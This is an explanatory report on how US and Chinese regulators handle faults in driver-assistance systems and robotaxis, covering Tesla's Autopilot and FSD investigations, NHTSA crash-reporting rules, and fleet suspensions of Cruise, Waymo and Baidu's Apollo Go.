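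Because the remedy was software, Tesla could also revise it at any time, whereas a part replaced by a dealer stays in the car. After sending the remedy out, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra checks made after Autopilot starts and the period over which the system measured attention. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the changes, and did not say whether they made the checks stricter or looser.

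Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same crashes. One aimed to reduce hydroplaning, in which tires lose contact with a wet road, and another addressed high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the company had left the fixes out. When an update is not part of a recall, the manufacturer files no defect report or completion figures, and outsiders have little chance to check the update.

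NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla more time in August 2024 for some answers to the query that were originally due on 1 July. The target for completing the query was eight months, but NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### Smart Summon and unexpected braking

Other Tesla investigations have ended without a recall. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets owners use a phone app to call a parked car over a short distance, and they are supposed to supervise from outside the car. NHTSA opened an investigation into the feature on 6 January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026, according to the agency's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). NHTSA had identified 159 incidents among about 2,585,000 cars, Electrek reported. Ninety-seven of the incidents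 were crashes, and NHTSA recorded no injuries.

Most of the cars had bumped into parking gates, posts or other vehicles. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) described two cases in which snow covered the forward cameras and the car clipped a parked vehicle. Tesla responded with six over-the-air updates that improved the detection of blocked cameras. The first came nine days after the investigation opened and the last came on 20 November 2025, according to EVwire.

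Here Tesla could address the fault directly. A car that detects snow on its camera can stay still, whatever the owner does. But the owners also contributed to both snow incidents, because they did not stop the car when the app gave them no clear view.

The outcome is weaker evidence that the updates worked than it first seems. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, without finding that the updates had fixed the fault. Since there was no recall, Tesla did not have to publish how many cars had installed the updates.

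NHTSA gave a similar reason in July 2026 for closing an evaluation, begun in 2022, of 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency cited the low hazard to drivers.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and at red lights

Two larger investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can follow a route, change lanes and handle city streets while the driver watches. The Autopilot recall query does not cover that system.

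The first investigation began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026)). By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that NHTSA is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes.

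Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software that is supposed to detect when conditions such as sun glare or fog impair the cameras' view. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether this software detects the problem and alerts the driver early enough to respond. In several of the crashes, Full Self-Driving had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

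Tesla has already revised the software. But according to Tesla's own analysis, reported by Just Auto, the revision might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is also looking at six more crashes that may be related. It asked Tesla for more information on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and could still press for a recall.

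NHTSA announced the other investigation in October 2025, after 58 reports of cars on Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed nor admitted the problem. The investigation covered 2.88 million cars and would also examine how they behaved at railroad crossings.

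Tesla updated its software in the week of the announcement, and an update might fix a failure to stop at red lights. If Tesla's engineers can make the car reliably recognize the signal and stop, the owner only has to install the new version. The driver should still have braked, but the repair does not depend on making drivers more attentive.

### Faults in the software and faults in its use

Poor visibility is a harder case, because software cannot restore a view that fog has hidden from the camera. The car can slow down or warn the driver, but a warning helps only if the driver is ready to take over. Autopilot's defect depended on the driver even more, because its steering and braking could work exactly as Tesla intended while the driver looked at a phone.

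After a crash, it can be hard to tell whether the software or the driver was at fault. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. NTSB investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). An update to the steering software would not have addressed that action.

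A maker can still limit some misuse. Tesla knew that drivers were using Autosteer on roads it was not designed for, and the remedy made attention checks stricter near traffic controls off the highway, so the car can detect at least some of these situations. Tesla could have blocked Autosteer there, or prevented it from starting while the cabin camera was covered. These restrictions would have depended less on the driver's cooperation than a warning does. But they would also have limited when customers, including careful ones, could use Autosteer, and Tesla already considered those customers responsible for driving.

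Tesla did accept one restriction of this kind on cars it does not own. If a driver repeatedly ignores the rules, Tesla suspends their use of Autopilot for a week, but they can still drive the car.

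## Crash reports: what companies know and what regulators are told

NHTSA learned of most of the crashes behind the Autopilot recall from the press or from reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order 2021-01. It issued the order in June 2021 because its older sources gave too little information. As Roach explained in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's justification for keeping the order, carmakers already reported deaths and some injuries every quarter, but only when somebody claimed that a defect was to blame. Those reports also did not identify which vehicles had automated systems.

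In May 2026 the order applied to 106 named companies that make or operate these systems. It requires nothing of owners or drivers. One of the companies is comma.ai, which develops openpilot. It has to report a crash if it hears of one, but an owner who crashes while running an altered copy of openpilot does not have to report it.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The 30-second margin accounts for cases in which the driver took over at the last moment or wrongly believed that the system was still on.

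| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person outside a car | Within five days | Within five days |
| An air bag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
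| Property damage only, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

These rules require much more of robotaxi companies. An operator must include a crash in its next monthly report even if the robotaxi only scraped a post on a public road. When a customer's car runs into a ditch while using driver assistance, the maker has to report it only if an air bag opens, someone goes to the hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's reason is that an automated driving system does all the driving, with no driver to step in.

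The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, and the order defines notice broadly. A signal from the car counts, as does a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company disputes it. (Laws that require AI developers to report incidents must also define when a company knows about one.) However, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must pass on new information it receives but does not have to seek more.

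A crash also has to involve physical contact, so Waymo's school-bus violations fell outside the order. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses because that would give companies more to report. The agency has to rely on other sources for faults that rarely cause a crash. When it questioned Tesla about cars that broke traffic laws on Full Self-Driving, it had 62 complaints and four media reports, but only 14 reports under the order. Drivers know something has gone wrong when they see the car run a red light. The balance was nearly the reverse in the Autopilot investigation, in which few owners had complained.

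### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 review

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had no crashes to include. An amendment that month extended the one-day deadline to five days and exempted the most minor robotaxi crashes. It also ended the empty monthly reports and most duplicate reports, in which several companies described the same crash.

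Roach gave two reasons for the longer deadline. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. Records from before and after June 2025 are not comparable, because a drop in robotaxi reports after that date could come entirely from the new exemption.

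In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged. It is planning a regulation to make the requirements permanent, because the order expires in April 2028. The agency refused one commenter's request to stop collecting Level 2 reports, saying that these reports had informed numerous investigations. The reports prompted the investigation into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, for example, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

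### A same-day report from Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and reported that the child had minor injuries. It filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened an investigation that day into whether the car had been cautious enough on a street with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

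Waymo also knew in detail what the car had done. It said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Waymo also said a human driver would probably have hit the child at twice the speed, but that estimate comes from the company's own model.

Under the old rule, the written report would have been due on 24 January. The extra four days made little difference because Waymo had already contacted the agency. But the order did not require that early contact, and a company has more reason to make it when a crash is likely to make the news that day. An early account can also be incomplete, as when the robotaxi company Cruise omitted a crucial fact about a crash in 2023.

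If a privately owned car had hit the child while using driver assistance, its manufacturer would have had the same five days to report the crash after learning of it. But the manufacturer might never have learned of it, because an impact at 6 mph would probably not set off an air bag, and the driver would be more likely to call the police and an insurer than the manufacturer.

### How equal crash rates produce unequal reports

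NHTSA's guide to the data warns that companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. Level 2 cars generally belong to private owners, and some makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on, and the car may hold no record of it. Other makers receive detailed data wirelessly almost immediately. A robotaxi operator has the car's sensor data and gets the damaged car back.

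In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi operator and two carmakers each have cars that drive a total of 50 million miles and have 100 crashes, or 2 per million miles. For each company, 20 of the crashes are serious enough that any company would have to report them, and the other 80 cause only property damage of more than $1,000. The robotaxi operator learns of every crash. One carmaker has good wireless data and learns of 15 of its 20 serious crashes, while the other relies on complaints and learns of five.

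| | Robotaxi operator | Carmaker with wireless data | Carmaker relying on complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Serious crashes reported | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Minor crashes reported | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reported | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The robotaxis appear to crash nearly seven times as often as the first carmaker's cars and 20 times as often as the second's. Counting only serious crashes narrows the gap, but the robotaxi operator still looks worst. The carmaker that knows least about its cars looks best, so a company that invests in better crash detection can have a worse public record.

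Outsiders usually cannot calculate these rates because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far the vehicles travel. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, NHTSA replied that the order was an early-warning system and not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparison, though it can still request mileage during an investigation. This position is reasonable for an agency that looks for defects, since several similar crashes can justify an investigation whatever the overall rate. Without mileage, however, the totals are a poor guide to which kind of car is safer. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, even though there are millions of Level 2 cars and only thousands of robotaxis. Nearly half of the reports on automated driving systems (2,615) are for minor crashes that the makers of Level 2 cars would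 not have to report.

Comparisons between carmakers have the same weakness. By August 2025 Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*. Tesla has sold many cars with driver assistance, and its drivers may use it more than other drivers do. Tesla also has a wireless connection to its cars, so it may learn of crashes that other makers miss.

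### The audit of Tesla's late reports

A wireless connection helps only if the data arrive and someone looks at them. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into whether Tesla was complying with the agency's crash-reporting order. NHTSA had noticed that Tesla was reporting many crashes several months or more after they happened, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. NHTSA listed 123 reports in all.

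Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. The reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so if a fault kept the data from reaching Tesla, some of the reports may have been on time despite the delay. That defense is much weaker if Tesla had the data and failed to process them. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash. A late report can bring the same daily fines that NHTSA threatened in its letter to Waymo, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

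NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) to Tesla describes several possible failures. Communication modules in some cars may not have worked properly. Tesla had also found that certain data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and it had begun searching its older data for missed crashes. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished that search and whether any other data might still be incomplete.

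The letter also lists some of the ways Tesla said it had learned of the crashes, including internal data reviews, a spoken report from an employee, a data privacy request and the NTSB. Tesla therefore sometimes found out about a crash in one of its connected cars because a person or a federal agency brought it up. A robotaxi operator's data system could also miss a crash, but the operator would find it harder to overlook a damaged car of its own.

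In the first version of its letter, dated 25 September 2025, NHTSA wrote that it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to the agency. It asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. In the revised letter of 10 October, NHTSA dropped that demand and asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when its own data do not support them. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that Tesla attributed to a drunk driver. The order covers allegations, so Tesla generally has to report a crash if someone alleges that driver assistance was on, even if Tesla is right about the cause. It can give its own version in the report.

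Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. The audit was still open in April 2026, according to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a blog post by the parts seller TParts. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result since.

### What companies keep from the public

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but a company can ask it to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative, a written description of what happened. The agency withholds these items until its chief counsel rules on the request. NHTSA still receives the full report, so the redactions limit only what the public knows.

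Private ownership could explain some gaps in Tesla's reports on customers' cars, since Tesla may know little about a crash and has its customers' privacy to consider. Both reasons are weaker for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which the company runs itself. The cars had a safety monitor on board in 2025, but the order still treats them as automated driving systems. Between July and November 2025, Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes, including a collision with a cyclist and a crash that caused a minor injury. It redacted the narratives in all nine reports, Electrek reported, while Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox, published theirs. Since all three companies operate their own cars and file the same form, ownership doesn't explain why Tesla chose to redact its narratives.

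Withholding crash narratives may not even help Tesla. In one narrative Waymo published, its car had stopped for a pedestrian when another car hit it from behind. Without the narrative, readers would see only one more crash in Waymo's total. Tesla's cars may have been equally blameless in some of their nine crashes, as Electrek acknowledged, but readers can't tell which.

Journalists have calculated crash rates from these reports anyway. TechSpot put Tesla's robotaxis at one crash per 62,500 miles, based on four crashes, and Waymo's cars at one per 98,600 miles, based on 1,267. Four crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and the two figures also reflect different reporting rules. Tesla launched its service in late June 2025, after the amendment. Waymo must have driven most of its 125 million miles before the amendment, when companies had to report every crash. Under the same rules, Waymo's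 rate would probably look somewhat better.

### The case for confidentiality

Tesla gave its reasons in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which accompanied its response to the audit. It argued that the response would show competitors what data its cars record and transmit, and how the company finds and investigates crashes. It also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand, and that vehicle identification numbers could reveal owners' identities. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the information confidential permanently, adding that the agency had long protected information of this kind. In December 2025 Tesla made a similar request for data on 22 crashes it had reported under the order (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

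The argument about competition is plausible for the audit response, which describes Tesla's internal methods. It is less convincing for a few sentences about a collision in a parking lot, particularly since Waymo, a competitor, publishes such accounts. Privacy is a good reason to hide an owner's identity, but NHTSA already removes the last six digits of the identification number and the exact date of the crash. The risk of bad publicity is real, but it would justify hiding almost any crash.

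A federal judge nevertheless accepted much of the case for secrecy when *The Washington Post* sued for Tesla safety records under the Freedom of Information Act. The judge found that releasing the narratives and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). NHTSA had not shown the same for the third item, whether the car was within its intended conditions. The ruling supports Tesla's right to ask for secrecy, but companies can still choose to publish this information.

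Of the three items, the software version matters most for checking a repair. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a car crashed because an update didn't fix the problem, as NHTSA suspected of the Autopilot remedy, or because the car never received the update.

### Fatal crashes behind the redactions

In the autumn of 2026, reporters began matching redacted crash reports to known deaths, as *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* describes (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's reports for July 2026 covered a record 236 driver-assistance crashes, including four fatal ones that nobody had publicly linked to Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). In another case, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man, but it redacted the details (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms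 Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* reported three additional cases (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

These findings show that the public record can omit a system's possible role in a death for months, but not that the system caused any of the deaths. The order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if the driver merely tried to turn it on. A crash like the one in Katy, Texas, where the driver overrode the software by flooring the accelerator, could therefore count as engaged. The record total for July might reflect more cars, more use of the system or more complete reporting after the audit.

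The narrative in a crash report is often needed to determine what should be corrected. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons. If the software stopped the cars, Tesla may need to change how it brakes or how it responds to an inattentive driver. If the cars had broken down or already been in a collision, a software update might not help.

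NHTSA can read the full narratives, but it has thousands to get through. According to Roach, its analysts spend about 15 minutes on most of them and more on the rest. Fifteen minutes may be enough to spot an obviously serious crash, but it leaves little time to compare one report with hundreds of others. Outside researchers could do some of that comparison if they had the narratives.

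## Stopping a whole fleet: Cruise, a power cut and Waymo's freeway ban

Some faults are so dangerous that the cars must stay off the road while engineers look for the cause. Because one company runs every robotaxi in a fleet, that company or its regulator can take all of them out of service with a single decision. A single failure can also stop many of them at once, sometimes in the middle of an intersection.

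### Cruise loses its permits

In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run autonomous cars on public roads. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), recounts how quickly Cruise gained and lost its permissions. In 2020 Cruise became the first company with a permit to test cars without a safety driver in parts of San Francisco. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo were both approved to carry paying passengers throughout the city without restriction.

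On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, dragged the victim while pulling over, and pinned them until emergency responders arrived. Later that year Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment, and it has since stopped operating.

Only one Cruise car hit the pedestrian, but the whole fleet lost permission to drive. A blanket suspension makes more sense for these cars than it would for human drivers, because the cars run the same software and another one in the same position would probably have done the same thing.

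Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and a driverless car needs a way to get out of traffic when something goes wrong. But a human driver who had just hit someone would normally get out and look before moving the car. Stopping a car safely requires some knowledge of what is around and under it. In two later incidents, many cars stopped in the wrong place.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

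On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major routes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally requested confirmation of its choice from a remote assistance worker before moving. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

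If workers could answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrived, 100 cars would be in the queue after ten minutes, and the next car to ask would wait five minutes for an answer. The queue would stop growing only when so many cars were stuck that the rest sent no more than 20 requests a minute. Waymo's account does not give the real numbers.

One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Mayor Daniel Lurie received reports that the cars were making traffic worse and obstructing emergency vehicles, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

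Each car behaved as Waymo had designed it to. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. A test with a few cars, or even a few hundred spread over a city with working traffic lights, would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday night. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. The service was running again by 6 p.m. on Sunday, according to ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025).

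It is less clear whose idea the pause was. Waymo presented it as a response to city officials, who were urging residents to stay off the streets. Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive that day and asked for the cars' immediate removal. The city could only ask, because California gives local governments little control over autonomous cars. Waymo agreed, although a month earlier it had not agreed when Austin's school district asked it to keep cars away from school buses. Pausing for one night in a city where many people were staying home probably cost Waymo much less than the Austin request would have.

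After the outage, Waymo began sending its cars more information about regional power cuts so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update the training it gives to police and fire crews. The software change should shorten the queue, though only another large outage will really test it. The change works partly by removing a human check, but losing that check may not matter much, since a remote worker's wrong answer later sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus in Austin.

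### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Wang noted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

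FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays one passenger's account of a car that halted just after a turn. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and left. Getting out worked on an ordinary street, but a passenger on an elevated road would have had to step into traffic.

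Five months later, Baidu still had not disclosed the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributed the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud system, which made the cars stop where they were. This fits what the agent told the passenger. If it is right, the same failure stopped Baidu's cars and left the company unable to move them, whereas Waymo could still direct its cars to park in San Francisco.

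Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the measure also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that China was granting authorizations again by late July. Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan in August, about four months after they stopped, in outlying districts with simpler roads.

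### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo's trouble on freeways developed more slowly. The company began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The next spring, its cars began driving into construction zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, lists one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. In each, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a zone where roadworks were planned. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

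That did not stop seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks on 18 May. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the underlying causes.

They found that the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of one. The second problem, like the school-bus fault, came from ranking two reasonable aims in the wrong order, so knowing in advance which ramps were closed would not have solved it.

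Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also made remote workers better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. An owner that knows which software each car is running can let the updated ones return first. The return was apparently gradual, because on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just starting.

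### The incidents return

The repair did not fix the problem. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. The car tried to get past and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

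Waymo called the incidents largely isolated and pointed out that they had caused no collisions or injuries. But "isolated" is hard to accept given how often they happened. The June recall report lists 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring, and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days in the autumn, after the repair. The rate per mile may have fallen, since Waymo's fleet grew in between and its freeway mileage may have grown faster, but the new software clearly had not solved the problem.

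On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California. A department spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* that the November incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Because an earlier fix had failed, the DMV would not let the cars stay on freeways while Waymo tried another.

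The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but by then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was reasonable, since a car with the same software could make the same mistake in Arizona.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet to address that fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

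The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, had no finished remedy, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways. If customers had owned the cars, each owner would have had to decide whether to keep using the feature in the meantime.

Waymo had done something similar that spring, after a recall over flooded roads. NHTSA's acknowledgment of that recall lists an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. Every affected car had received it by 20 April, while Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

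### Withdrawing one function

Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets throughout the freeway ban. The company operates in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in only five. In those five, passengers who would have taken the freeway could still get a ride, though often a slower one.

A robotaxi already has limits on where and when it may drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. These limits can cover areas, types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Waymo only has to remove one type of road from the permitted list to stop freeway driving. This disrupts service much less than parking the whole fleet, so both the company and the regulator can justify doing it sooner.

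Banning cars from certain roads works less well for a fault that isn't tied to a place. A school bus, for example, may stop on almost any residential street, which is partly why Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating at certain hours. Restrictions can also move a risk elsewhere. A car diverted from a freeway drives more miles among pedestrians and cyclists, although Waymo has far more experience on those streets.

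Waymo could also still gather evidence under the ban that its next repair works. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applied to the deployment and driverless-testing permits. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

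| Occasion | What stopped | Who or what stopped it | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | All driverless operation in California | The state, by withdrawing permits | None; Cruise later ceased operations |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Waymo's service in the area | Waymo, after a call from the mayor | The next day |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 cars, then Baidu's whole service in the city | A system failure, then Baidu | Partial, after about four months |
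| Waymo's freeway driving, November 2026 | Freeway trips only | The state in California; Waymo elsewhere | No date set |

### Why one permit makes a fleet easy to stop

The DMV took Waymo off California's freeways by changing the conditions of one company's permits. Waymo then had to change the behavior of every car, and the DMV did not need access to any car or software. Compliance is also easy to check, because anyone can see a driverless Waymo car on a freeway.

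The permit also requires Waymo to prove to the DMV that its corrections work before the restriction is lifted. Potter reported that Waymo must show its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In a federal recall, the regulator has the burden of proof, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road while NHTSA gathered evidence about whether the school-bus repair was good enough.

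But a regulator has to know when to act on a permit. SFCTA found in September 2025 that companies did not have to report any data to the DMV under a deployment permit, and that the DMV had set no minimum standard for safety performance. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues separate permits for passenger services, collects data, but the companies had heavily redacted the first reports under its newest rules. Federal crash reports would not have revealed the freeway incidents, which involved no collisions. The DMV could act more easily in November 2026 because Waymo had already filed one recall for the same problem and a video of the traffic break had spread widely on social media.

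SFCTA proposed a more gradual system with five stages, from tests with a safety driver to unrestricted commercial service. At each stage, the state would set limits on things such as fleet size, operating hours and road types. A company would advance by meeting standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews, and the regulator could move it back a stage if its performance got worse. The regulator could then have cut a fleet's size after an episode like the power cut, even if no car had hit anything. SFCTA tested the idea on invented data because the real data were too limited, so nobody knows how well its thresholds would work.

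Governments with broad powers to stop a fleet can also use them too widely. China's suspension of new licenses held back companies whose cars had not been part of the Wuhan outage. Regulators may have good reason to check whether competitors have the same weakness, but a company gains little from investing in a more robust system if the state treats it the same as one that hasn't.

### A driver-assistance feature in customers' cars

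No equivalent permit exists for a feature such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in a customer's car. The law treats the person at the wheel as the driver, and that person already has a license. The state can suspend that license if the driver breaks the law, but this doesn't affect other cars with the same software.

Regulators therefore depend mainly on the recall. The Autopilot recall came nearly 28 months after NHTSA opened its first investigation, whereas the DMV restricted Waymo six days after the incident near Burlingame. The six-day figure overstates the DMV's speed, because Waymo's cars had been entering construction zones since April. The ban came seven months after the first incident in Phoenix, and Waymo had itself twice restricted freeway driving in that time.

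In principle, a carmaker could use a recall to do what Waymo did with its own fleet, sending customers' cars an update that switches the feature off or limits it to certain roads until a proper repair is ready. Tesla can already suspend Autopilot for individual drivers who ignore warnings, so the technology is not the main obstacle. The harder problem is that owners have paid for the feature, while robotaxi passengers pay only for a ride. A maker that takes the feature away for months can expect complaints and claims for compensation.

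Switching a feature off by update would also take longer on individually owned cars. Waymo updated its fleet in 13 days in June, and could keep unrepaired cars off freeways in the meantime. More than 200,000 Teslas, many times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet, still lacked the Autopilot remedy after about 110 days.

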